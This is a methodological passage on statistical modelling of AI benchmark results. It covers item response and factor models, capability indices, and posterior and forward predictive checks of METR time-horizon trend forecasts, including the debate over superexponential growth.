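Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) reported Q3 for five well-known benchmarks in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They fitted a separate item response model to each benchmark, using results from 3,467 to 4,680 AI systems. The model includes a third parameter for each item to account for weak systems getting it right by luck. A program then gave each system the items that were most informative about its ability. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, about 41 items were enough to predict a system's accuracy on 5,600 items with an average error of two percentage points. One ability number per system therefore predicts accuracy well within this benchmark.

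The mean Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011 on all five benchmarks. After Li and colleagues adjusted for the mean, about 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20 on HellaSwag and on ARC, a science test. The share was 2.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 0.2% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Li and colleagues concluded that local independence holds reasonably well, and that the exceptions probably share a template or topic.

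The mean Q3 is weak evidence for this conclusion because fitting keeps it close to zero. The 1% of item pairs with a Q3 above 0.20 is more informative. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, so about 50 would be above 0.20. If the systems were independent of each other, each Q3 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.016, and simulated data would almost never contain even one pair above 0.20.

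But many systems on this leaderboard are modified versions of a few base systems. If the thousands of entries carried only as much information as 135 independent systems, chance alone would put about 1% of pairs above 0.20. Simulating from the fitted model can't distinguish the effect of related systems from dependence between the items, because the model also assumes that the systems are independent. An evaluator could get a clearer answer by keeping one version of each base system and repeating the analysis.

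Li and colleagues also removed some items before fitting, including those whose results barely correlated with the total score. Removing these items is sensible when designing a shorter test, but they are the ones that a single ability explains worst. The study's findings therefore apply to a selected set of items within each benchmark, and don't show whether one number can cover several benchmarks.

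### Six benchmarks together

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied several benchmarks at once. They used the answers of more than 4,000 AI systems to about 20,700 items from six benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning. They drew random samples of items 400 times and compared six statistical models on them. The models differ in how they connect the benchmarks:

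| Model | Assumption about abilities | Fit to correlations (CFI) | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| General | One for everything | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability acting through one for each benchmark | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated | One for each benchmark, free to correlate | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus unrelated extras for each benchmark | 0.80 | 0.91 |
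| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the extras may correlate | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The figures are medians across the samples. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model reproduces the correlations between items than one that treats the items as uncorrelated. By convention, a CFI of 0.95 or more is good. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

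BIC ranked the correlated bifactor model first in essentially every sample, but that model predicted held-out answers barely better than guessing. The plain bifactor model predicted them best. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible models can fit accidental patterns. When they shuffled the items among the benchmarks and refitted the correlated bifactor model, its CFI fell by only about 0.02, so most of its good fit had little to do with which benchmark an item came from. They used the plain bifactor model for the rest of their analysis.

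No model reached 0.95 on the comparative fit index (CFI), the usual threshold for good fit, though Hardy and colleagues caution that this threshold comes from studies with far fewer items and test-takers. The typical gap between observed and predicted correlations was about 0.14 for the general model, 0.12 for the bifactor model and 0.10 for the correlated bifactor model. These errors are large if the goal is to learn how abilities are related.

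A good held-out score is weak evidence on whether one ability number is enough. The independent model predicted held-out answers almost as well as the best model, even though it makes the plainly false assumption that a system's skill in mathematics is unrelated to its skill in science. Predicting one more answer on a benchmark mainly requires an estimate of how well the system does on that benchmark. The false assumption would matter much more for predicting results on a benchmark the system had never attempted.

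Hardy and colleagues then tested for local dependence directly. For each pair of items, they calculated how strongly the data favoured letting the two residuals correlate, and estimated the correlation's size and direction. Averaging over many samples helped them separate lasting patterns from quirks of particular items. Some dependence remained under all six models, which generally underestimated how closely items from different benchmarks were related.

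In one exception, the models overestimated the association between items that test instruction following and items from MuSR, a test of informal multi-step reasoning. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a system to follow instructions may slightly weaken this kind of reasoning. The test can detect associations that the models miss, but it can't identify their causes. Some could arise because systems lose marks on many items by formatting their answers wrongly.

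These problems matter most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked systems by general ability, after adjusting for features such as size and who submitted them, the order was broadly similar to the original. But only one of the roughly 40 systems in the original top 1% stayed there.

### When two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything that a general index misses. Zhu used data saved on 6 July 2026 from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The data had enough results for 421 entries on 12 benchmarks, where an entry is an AI system at one reasoning setting. Zhu ran the main tests on the 96 entries that had all 12 scores. Four of the benchmarks were economic: one of professional tasks, one of work at a computer's command line, and two of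 multi-step tool use.

Zhu first tested how many factors underlie the correlations between 12 benchmarks. The correlation matrix has 12 eigenvalues, which add up to 12 and measure how much of the variation lies along each of 12 separate dimensions. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total, and the second was 0.91. Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares these values with the eigenvalues of random data in which the benchmarks are unrelated. The thresholds, set at the 95th percentile of the random values, were 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second, so only the first exceeded its threshold. By the rule fixed in advance, the benchmarks therefore measured one factor, and the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. Selecting the number of factors by BIC instead gave four.

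In the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark, summarised the other 11 by either their average or three factors, and used the summary to predict the hidden scores of entries left out of the fitting. For the four economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. For the other eight benchmarks, the error fell by 0.048 on average. With four factors, the reduction on the economic benchmarks rose to 0.058, and a fifth factor added almost nothing, so held-out error and BIC supported a similar number of factors.

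This result depends on the prediction method. Zhu used ridge regression, a linear method, and a second linear method gave almost the same improvement. Two methods based on decision trees did much worse with three factors than with the average. They predicted less well than ridge regression even when given only the average. That is a reason to trust them less, but Zhu had not chosen a method in advance.

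Some of the gain may come from better weighting, which would not require the economic benchmarks to measure a distinct ability. The baseline, a plain average, gives every benchmark the same weight, while a regression on three factors can give more weight to the relevant ones. Zhu left the other economic benchmarks in the data when predicting each one, and acknowledges that removing all four together would be a sharper test.

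Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. A dimension counts as a factor only if it accounts for more variation than random data would produce, whereas it can improve a prediction by reducing the error slightly but reliably. Zhu adds that 96 entries is a small sample for the structural test. But more data alone might not have changed the verdict, because even in an unlimited sample, unrelated benchmarks have eigenvalues of one, which is still above 0.91.

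The choice of simulated data matters more. Parallel analysis compares the benchmarks with data that have no structure, but to test whether one factor is enough, the analyst should simulate from a fitted one-factor model. If all 12 benchmarks were equally related to that factor, the other 11 eigenvalues would average about 0.22, and the largest of them would typically be about 0.4 in a sample of 96. The observed value is 0.91, but a single benchmark that was only loosely related to the others could also produce a value that high. The analyst could allow for this by simulating with the estimated strength of each benchmark's relationship to the factor.

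### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single scale for AI systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which applies an item response model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Benchmarks that have some systems in common can be placed on the same scale, so researchers can compare an old system with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI sets the scale's zero point and unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

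Epoch AI points out that estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, although the model does not use dates. This suggests that the scale tracks real progress. It is weaker evidence for a single ability, because several abilities that improved together would also produce a steady rise.

Suppose general progress over time accounts for 95% of the variance in mathematical ability and 95% of the variance in coding ability, and the rest of each is independent. Across systems released over several years, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.95, and either one explains 90% of the variance in the other. Among systems released on the same day, the correlation is zero. A one-number model would predict held-out scores very well on the full leaderboard, but it would not help a buyer tell which of today's best coding systems is also good at mathematics. It could also mislead a forecaster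 if developers began to concentrate on coding.

Zhu's data partly fit this picture. Release date explained about half the variance in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from each benchmark, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the fall included zero. Zhu therefore recommends that buyers compare systems released around the same time. An evaluator could similarly test a capability index by scoring its predictions within short release periods.

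The choice of scale may matter little for broad comparisons. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, repeated two of its main comparisons with two other capability scales, and neither result changed direction.

An index can also represent some kinds of dependence directly. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts Epoch's method to use several results from each run, namely which performance measures beat a human reference and by how much the final score beat it. A lucky run would raise all of these together, so the model includes an effect for each run that its results share. The index orders the systems almost exactly as their pass rates do, so the order alone would give an evaluator little reason to prefer the more careful model. The model matters more for estimating how much evidence each run provides.

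### What the UK AI Security Institute recommends

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analysing evaluations. It uses hierarchical models, which give each group of tasks its own estimate, based partly on results from the other groups. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance at roughly two thirds, midway between the two groups. Both figures could be useful summaries, but they don't describe how well the system codes.

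Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating from the prior to see whether its predictions are reasonable. After fitting, they check convergence, meaning whether the software has explored the posterior properly. They choose between models using WAIC, which estimates how well each model would predict new data. They recommend WAIC partly because an evaluator wants to know how a system will perform in real use.

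These steps could still leave an evaluator with a model that misdescribes the data. WAIC ranks only the models on the list, and a badly wrong model can converge perfectly. The model with a single pass probability for the earlier 12 tasks would converge easily, because its posterior is a simple curve with one peak. Luettgau and colleagues mention posterior predictive checks but do not cover them. For an evaluation with several groups of tasks, a useful check would be to calculate the average Q3 within each group and compare it with the same average in replicated data. A higher value in the real data would mean that systems have strengths in that group which their overall ability doesn't explain.

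## Can a check on past results show that a forecast is wrong?

A posterior predictive check can show that a trend model misfits the results evaluators already have. It can't show that a model that fits those results well will mispredict later ones, because the replicated data cover the same release dates as the real data.

Suppose two trend models give identical probabilities to every result up to today and differ only afterwards. They have the same marginal likelihood, distribution of replicated data and held-out scores, and more runs of existing AI systems won't help an analyst choose between them. An analyst who starts with odds of three to one on the first model still has those odds after seeing all the data. Real trend models for time horizons are close to this case.

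### Four curves with similar scores and different dates

In February 2026 Moss fitted a Bayesian model to METR's data, trying four curves for how a system's ability depends on its release date. One is a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean date (95% interval) |
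|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss included 125 years because some forecasters use it as the threshold for an AI system that can fully automate coding. The curves' leave-one-out scores differed by at most about six points in total across thousands of results. Those scores don't test how well a curve predicts a new system, because each system's other results stay in the data. A predictive check on past horizons would hardly distinguish the curves either, because they are nearly the same over that period.

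A Bayes factor would give a definite number but would depend heavily on the prior for the amount of bending, as Lindley's paradox illustrates. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

Moss writes, "Your priors rule here." An analyst who starts with even odds on the linear and quadratic curves gets an average date of about March 2031 for the 125-year horizon. Putting 90% on the linear curve moves the average to spring 2032. An analyst who gives the saturating curve a 25% prior must accept a roughly 25% probability that the horizon never reaches 125 years.

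Waiting for new results will distinguish the curves only slowly. If a system reaches a one-month horizon at any time between March and October 2028, the date will fall inside the 95% intervals of all three curves that reach that horizon. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats human task times as exactly known.

### A kink that the scores barely register

When Moss added METR's older systems, the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. The four curves' scores still differed by only about three points, and ranking them again fails to show that they all miss the kink. A predictive check could detect this with a suitable discrepancy statistic, such as the growth rate after the start of 2024 divided by the rate before. Data simulated from a straight trend would usually give a ratio near one.

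Korenblit fitted a trend made of two straight lines. The slope after the break, in early 2024, was more than seven times the slope before it. Yet this trend got only 64% of the stacking weight when compared with a single straight line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". The break looks obvious on a graph of horizons against dates because of a few old systems, but those systems contribute only a small part of the score, which adds up thousands of separate results.

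Some of the kink may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. The best systems passed through most of it between 2023 and early 2025. But growth stayed fast after they left it, so the flat stretch can't fully explain the kink.

Moss doubts that the early systems belong in a forecast. Dropping them makes a smooth curve fit better, but it also discards the only evidence in the data that the growth rate can change abruptly. A forecaster who drops them should at least widen the error bars to allow for another such change.

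### A sigmoid and its ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier systems, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The sigmoid's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

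The comparison of errors isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR chose its line to minimise squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest systems, because their horizons are the longest. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of three seconds is wrong by a factor of 20 but adds less than one to the sum of squared errors. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 20% adds more than 1,100.

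Another result from Ge and colleagues shows how misleading squared error can be. They fitted a model that multiplies one exponential curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. METR's exponential is in effect a special case of this model, so the larger model should be able to fit at least as well. But its squared error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because they had fitted it to passes and fails rather than to the horizons.

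Later measurements are a better test of the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues don't give a figure for its ceiling, but it can be calculated from the inflection point, where a sigmoid is at half its maximum. On its original task suite, METR put o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109. The curve was therefore at roughly 103 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes.

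Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, 40% above the ceiling. Its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this measurement alone doesn't refute the curve. METR had published it before the preprint's date of February 2026, but Ge and colleagues' data didn't include it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

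By then METR had changed its task suite, and GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks than on the old ones. If the sigmoid's ceiling rose by the same proportion, it would be about 5.3 hours, which is at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. The sigmoid with this ceiling is therefore very probably wrong, even after a generous allowance for the new tasks.

A sigmoid with a much higher ceiling would pass the check, because one that levels off at 1,000 hours is almost indistinguishable from an exponential up to 12 hours. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting sigmoids, since before growth slows, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the curve, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

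Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They preferred the explanation that basic ability had levelled off and that reasoning, a newer technology, was temporarily keeping growth fast. In that model, progress in reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026, and the forecast falls below METR's from about July. The early evidence is against this forecast, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

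### The original exponential

METR's own forecast also did badly over the following year. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 59 minutes. A year later the trend gives

59 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 194 minutes

or a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours, which is 1.9 doublings more. On the seven-month trend, a system like that would have arrived some 13 months later than it did.

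Measurement error could explain part of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval on the original suite went up to 94 minutes, and the trend from there reaches 5.1 hours, close to the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. The forecast does not fail on the original suite alone, where the trend from 59 minutes gives 144 minutes for November 2025, which is inside Opus 4.5's interval.

If the forecast did fail, the assumed growth rate may have been wrong, rather than the assumption of exponential growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six systems. Those rates give between 5.2 and 15.7 hours for February 2026. The measured value falls within that range, so an exponential fitted to recent systems would have passed the test.

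An early look could also mislead. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) compared the year's results with an earlier argument for very fast progress, under which the horizon might have reached eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025 and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Six months of growth at that pace from GPT-5's horizon gives about 5.8 hours, or about 9.1 hours starting from its result on the new suite. Opus 4.6's horizon was longer than both figures, although both are inside its interval.

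### Eight curves and a moving cutoff

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more systematic test. The candidates were a single straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, and five curves that accelerate by different amounts. The researchers fitted each candidate to the earliest systems, at least four or five of them, and scored its predictions for all later ones. Then they added the next system to the fitting data and repeated the process. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

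The comparison covered four measures of capability: the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a mathematics index, and an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. Overall, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems predicted best on the first three. Reasoning systems had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning systems. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't focused on in training, but it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning systems appeared.

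Testing curves on later systems is much closer to forecasting than Moss's leave-one-out scores are. It gives good evidence that a single straight line since 2023 forecasts three of these measures poorly, but it doesn't show which curve should replace that line. Epoch AI checked how easily the rankings changed when it dropped an observation or a block of them. For any single measure, several accelerating curves remained competitive, so the researchers couldn't determine a growth rate.

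The test also fits the curves without the later data, but the people who chose the curves had already seen it. An analyst in January 2024, when the tests on METR's data begin, would have had no reason to propose separate lines for reasoning systems, because OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, that September. Two lines describe that change well in retrospect but don't help predict the next change.

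Comparing curves by their errors also only ranks them. To learn whether the curve with the lowest error is good enough, an analyst would have to compare its errors with the errors its forecast predicted. An average miss of one doubling is acceptable if the forecast's interval was three doublings wide, but a serious failure if the interval was half a doubling wide.

### The dispute over superexponential growth

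The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon on such a curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher, argued that forecasters should put no more than about 5% of their confidence in a fit of this kind to METR's data. Growth had been faster over the previous year than over the previous five, but Hilton thought the cause was temporary. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train systems to reason, and they could expand that training very quickly because they had started with so little of it. Once it made up a large share of the total cost, its growth would have to slow.

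Hilton also had a theoretical reason for expecting exponential growth. A system training on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, so should the horizon. Hilton's alternative rule was to forecast one year ahead from the last year's data and five years ahead from the last five years' data, with wide error bars on the slope.

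One of the AI 2027 forecasters mostly agreed with Hilton that the data did little to distinguish the two kinds of growth, and gave conceptual reasons for the superexponential curve. This forecaster thought it very unlikely that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks would take as much extra training as going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks, because someone who can make steady progress on a project for a million years already has the planning and error-correcting skills to continue. Hilton doubted that such general skills exist, because a longer project also requires people to combine more parts, and more intricate ones.

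A separate critic, a computational physicist, ran the forecast model backwards from 2025 with the forecasters' own central parameters and compared the simulated past with METR's measurements. The superexponential version fitted the measurements badly. The test resembles Box's prior predictive check because the forecasters had set many of the parameters by judgement.

After the check, the forecasters traced much of the misfit to an error in their code, which made AI's contribution to research in earlier years slow progress. Correcting it delayed their median date for a superhuman coder by nine months in one version of the model. It also made the superexponential history fit much better and the exponential one worse. They said the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't run this test before publishing.

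The critic then fitted two different accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to the same data, and the fits were almost identical. One reaches infinity by 2030, and the other reaches a horizon of only a few months. BIC would penalise both equally, so it wouldn't help choose between them either.

Checks on past horizons cannot test the conceptual argument, which is mainly about tasks far longer than any in the data. The forecasters had also considered a curve that is exponential up to some point and superexponential afterwards. If that point is in the future, the curve passes every historical check that a plain exponential passes. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but warns that the forecasters' model is highly sensitive to the effect's strength, on which there is little data. In a later version of the model, changing the relevant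 parameter from 0.92 to 1, which removes the acceleration, moves the date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

Hilton has since found a possible counterexample in mathematics. The AI researcher Noam Brown had noticed that AI systems could solve problems that take an expert about five seconds, then one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes in successive years. The next step would have been roughly 15 hours, far too little for a Millennium Prize problem, so Brown expected AI to solve one no sooner than about 2028, but it did so in 2026. Hilton now says that strong evidence of superexponential growth in mathematics would count substantially against the argument for exponential growth.

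That evidence isn't available yet, because people announce the problems that AI systems solve, and estimating a time horizon at a fixed success rate also requires the problems they fail. A commenter pointed out that holding the success rate fixed changes Brown's dates considerably, and that Epoch's mathematics scores show no clear superexponential trend.

### A forward check, step by step

A forward check applies the logic of a predictive check to data from after the forecast:

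1. Choose a cutoff date. Keep only the systems evaluators had measured by then, on the task suite they were using.
2. Fit the trend model and draw a set of parameters from its posterior.
3. For each later release, simulate a true horizon, including the usual scatter of systems around the trend. Then simulate that system's passes and fails on the real tasks, and estimate a horizon from them in the way the evaluators do.
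4. Repeat this thousands of times and compare the simulated horizons with the measured ones, using a statistic chosen beforehand.
5. Move the cutoff later and start again.

The simulated results follow the distribution

Pr(later data | earlier data) = ∫ Pr(later data | θ) × posterior(θ | earlier data) dθ

where θ stands for the trend model's parameters. The logarithm of this probability, calculated for the results that actually occurred, is a held-out score. One fitted model can therefore give a ranking of the candidates and a test of whether the best one is adequate.

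Simulating the measurement in the third step matters a great deal, as a rough version of the check on METR's original trend shows. It is simplest to work in doublings. The uncertainty in the growth rate adds a standard deviation of about 0.2 doublings to a one-year forecast. The uncertainty in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, the starting point, adds about 0.4, and the lower half of Opus 4.6's interval implies about 0.6. Suppose individual systems also scatter around the trend by 0.5. If these errors are independent, the total is

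√(0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.9

The observed gap of 1.9 doublings is then a little over two standard deviations, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. Treating both horizons as exactly known reduces the total standard deviation to 0.54 doublings and the p-value to about one in 5,000, which makes a suggestive result look conclusive. Errors in human task times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler found that including them widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.

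Even 0.02 exaggerates the evidence, because people remember Opus 4.6 for being so far above the trend. An analyst should decide in advance to use either every frontier system released within a year or the highest horizon in that year, and apply the same rule to the simulated data.

A low p-value would also be ambiguous. It could mean that the model's growth rate was too low, that growth is accelerating, that a break occurred, or that the model assumed too little scatter. The analyst would have to fit those alternatives and test them on even later systems.

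### Few systems, changing tasks and a change of regime

Forward checks on time horizons have very little data. METR's January 2026 release included 11 systems that had set a new record, several of them from the same developers. Systems from one developer often share training methods, so two of them can beat a forecast for the same reason.

The tasks have changed too. METR's new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the systems were mostly the same. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of recent systems rose. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the old measurements would have appeared to underestimate progress. To prevent this, evaluators can run several old systems on every new suite, or keep a fixed set of old tasks alongside the new ones.

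A fixed suite eventually becomes too easy. METR warned about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. A one-month horizon is more than three doublings beyond that limit, so the suite couldn't have tested the forecasts that matter most.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, AI systems did worse on the tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A trend model could therefore pass every forward check on automatically scored tasks and still mislead people about research work as a whole.

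The conditions that produced the trend can change as well. In the same month, METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how much AI research had accelerated at Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that it found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. If so, a trend fitted to earlier years could have passed every check then and still be wrong now. Hilton opposed superexponential fits to the old data, but had expected this kind of feedback to speed up growth eventually and had said that the old measurements held almost no information about it.

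A forward check would detect such a change only after a delay. If the doubling time halves from 130 days to 65, the old forecast falls behind by about 2.8 doublings a year. With the standard deviation of 0.9 from the earlier example, the gap takes nearly eight months to reach two standard deviations for a single system. If developers release better systems only every few months and evaluators need weeks to test each one, a forecaster might wait most of a year for a clear warning. Measuring several systems on a better suite would shorten the delay, and evidence from inside companies, like METR's at Anthropic, could arrive sooner.

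Forecasters can make these checks easier by committing to near-term predictions. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. It also calculated that if the recent pace instead continued through 2027, horizons would reach about six months of human work by early 2028. Evaluators can check for the predicted slowdown well before they can check a forecast for 2032.
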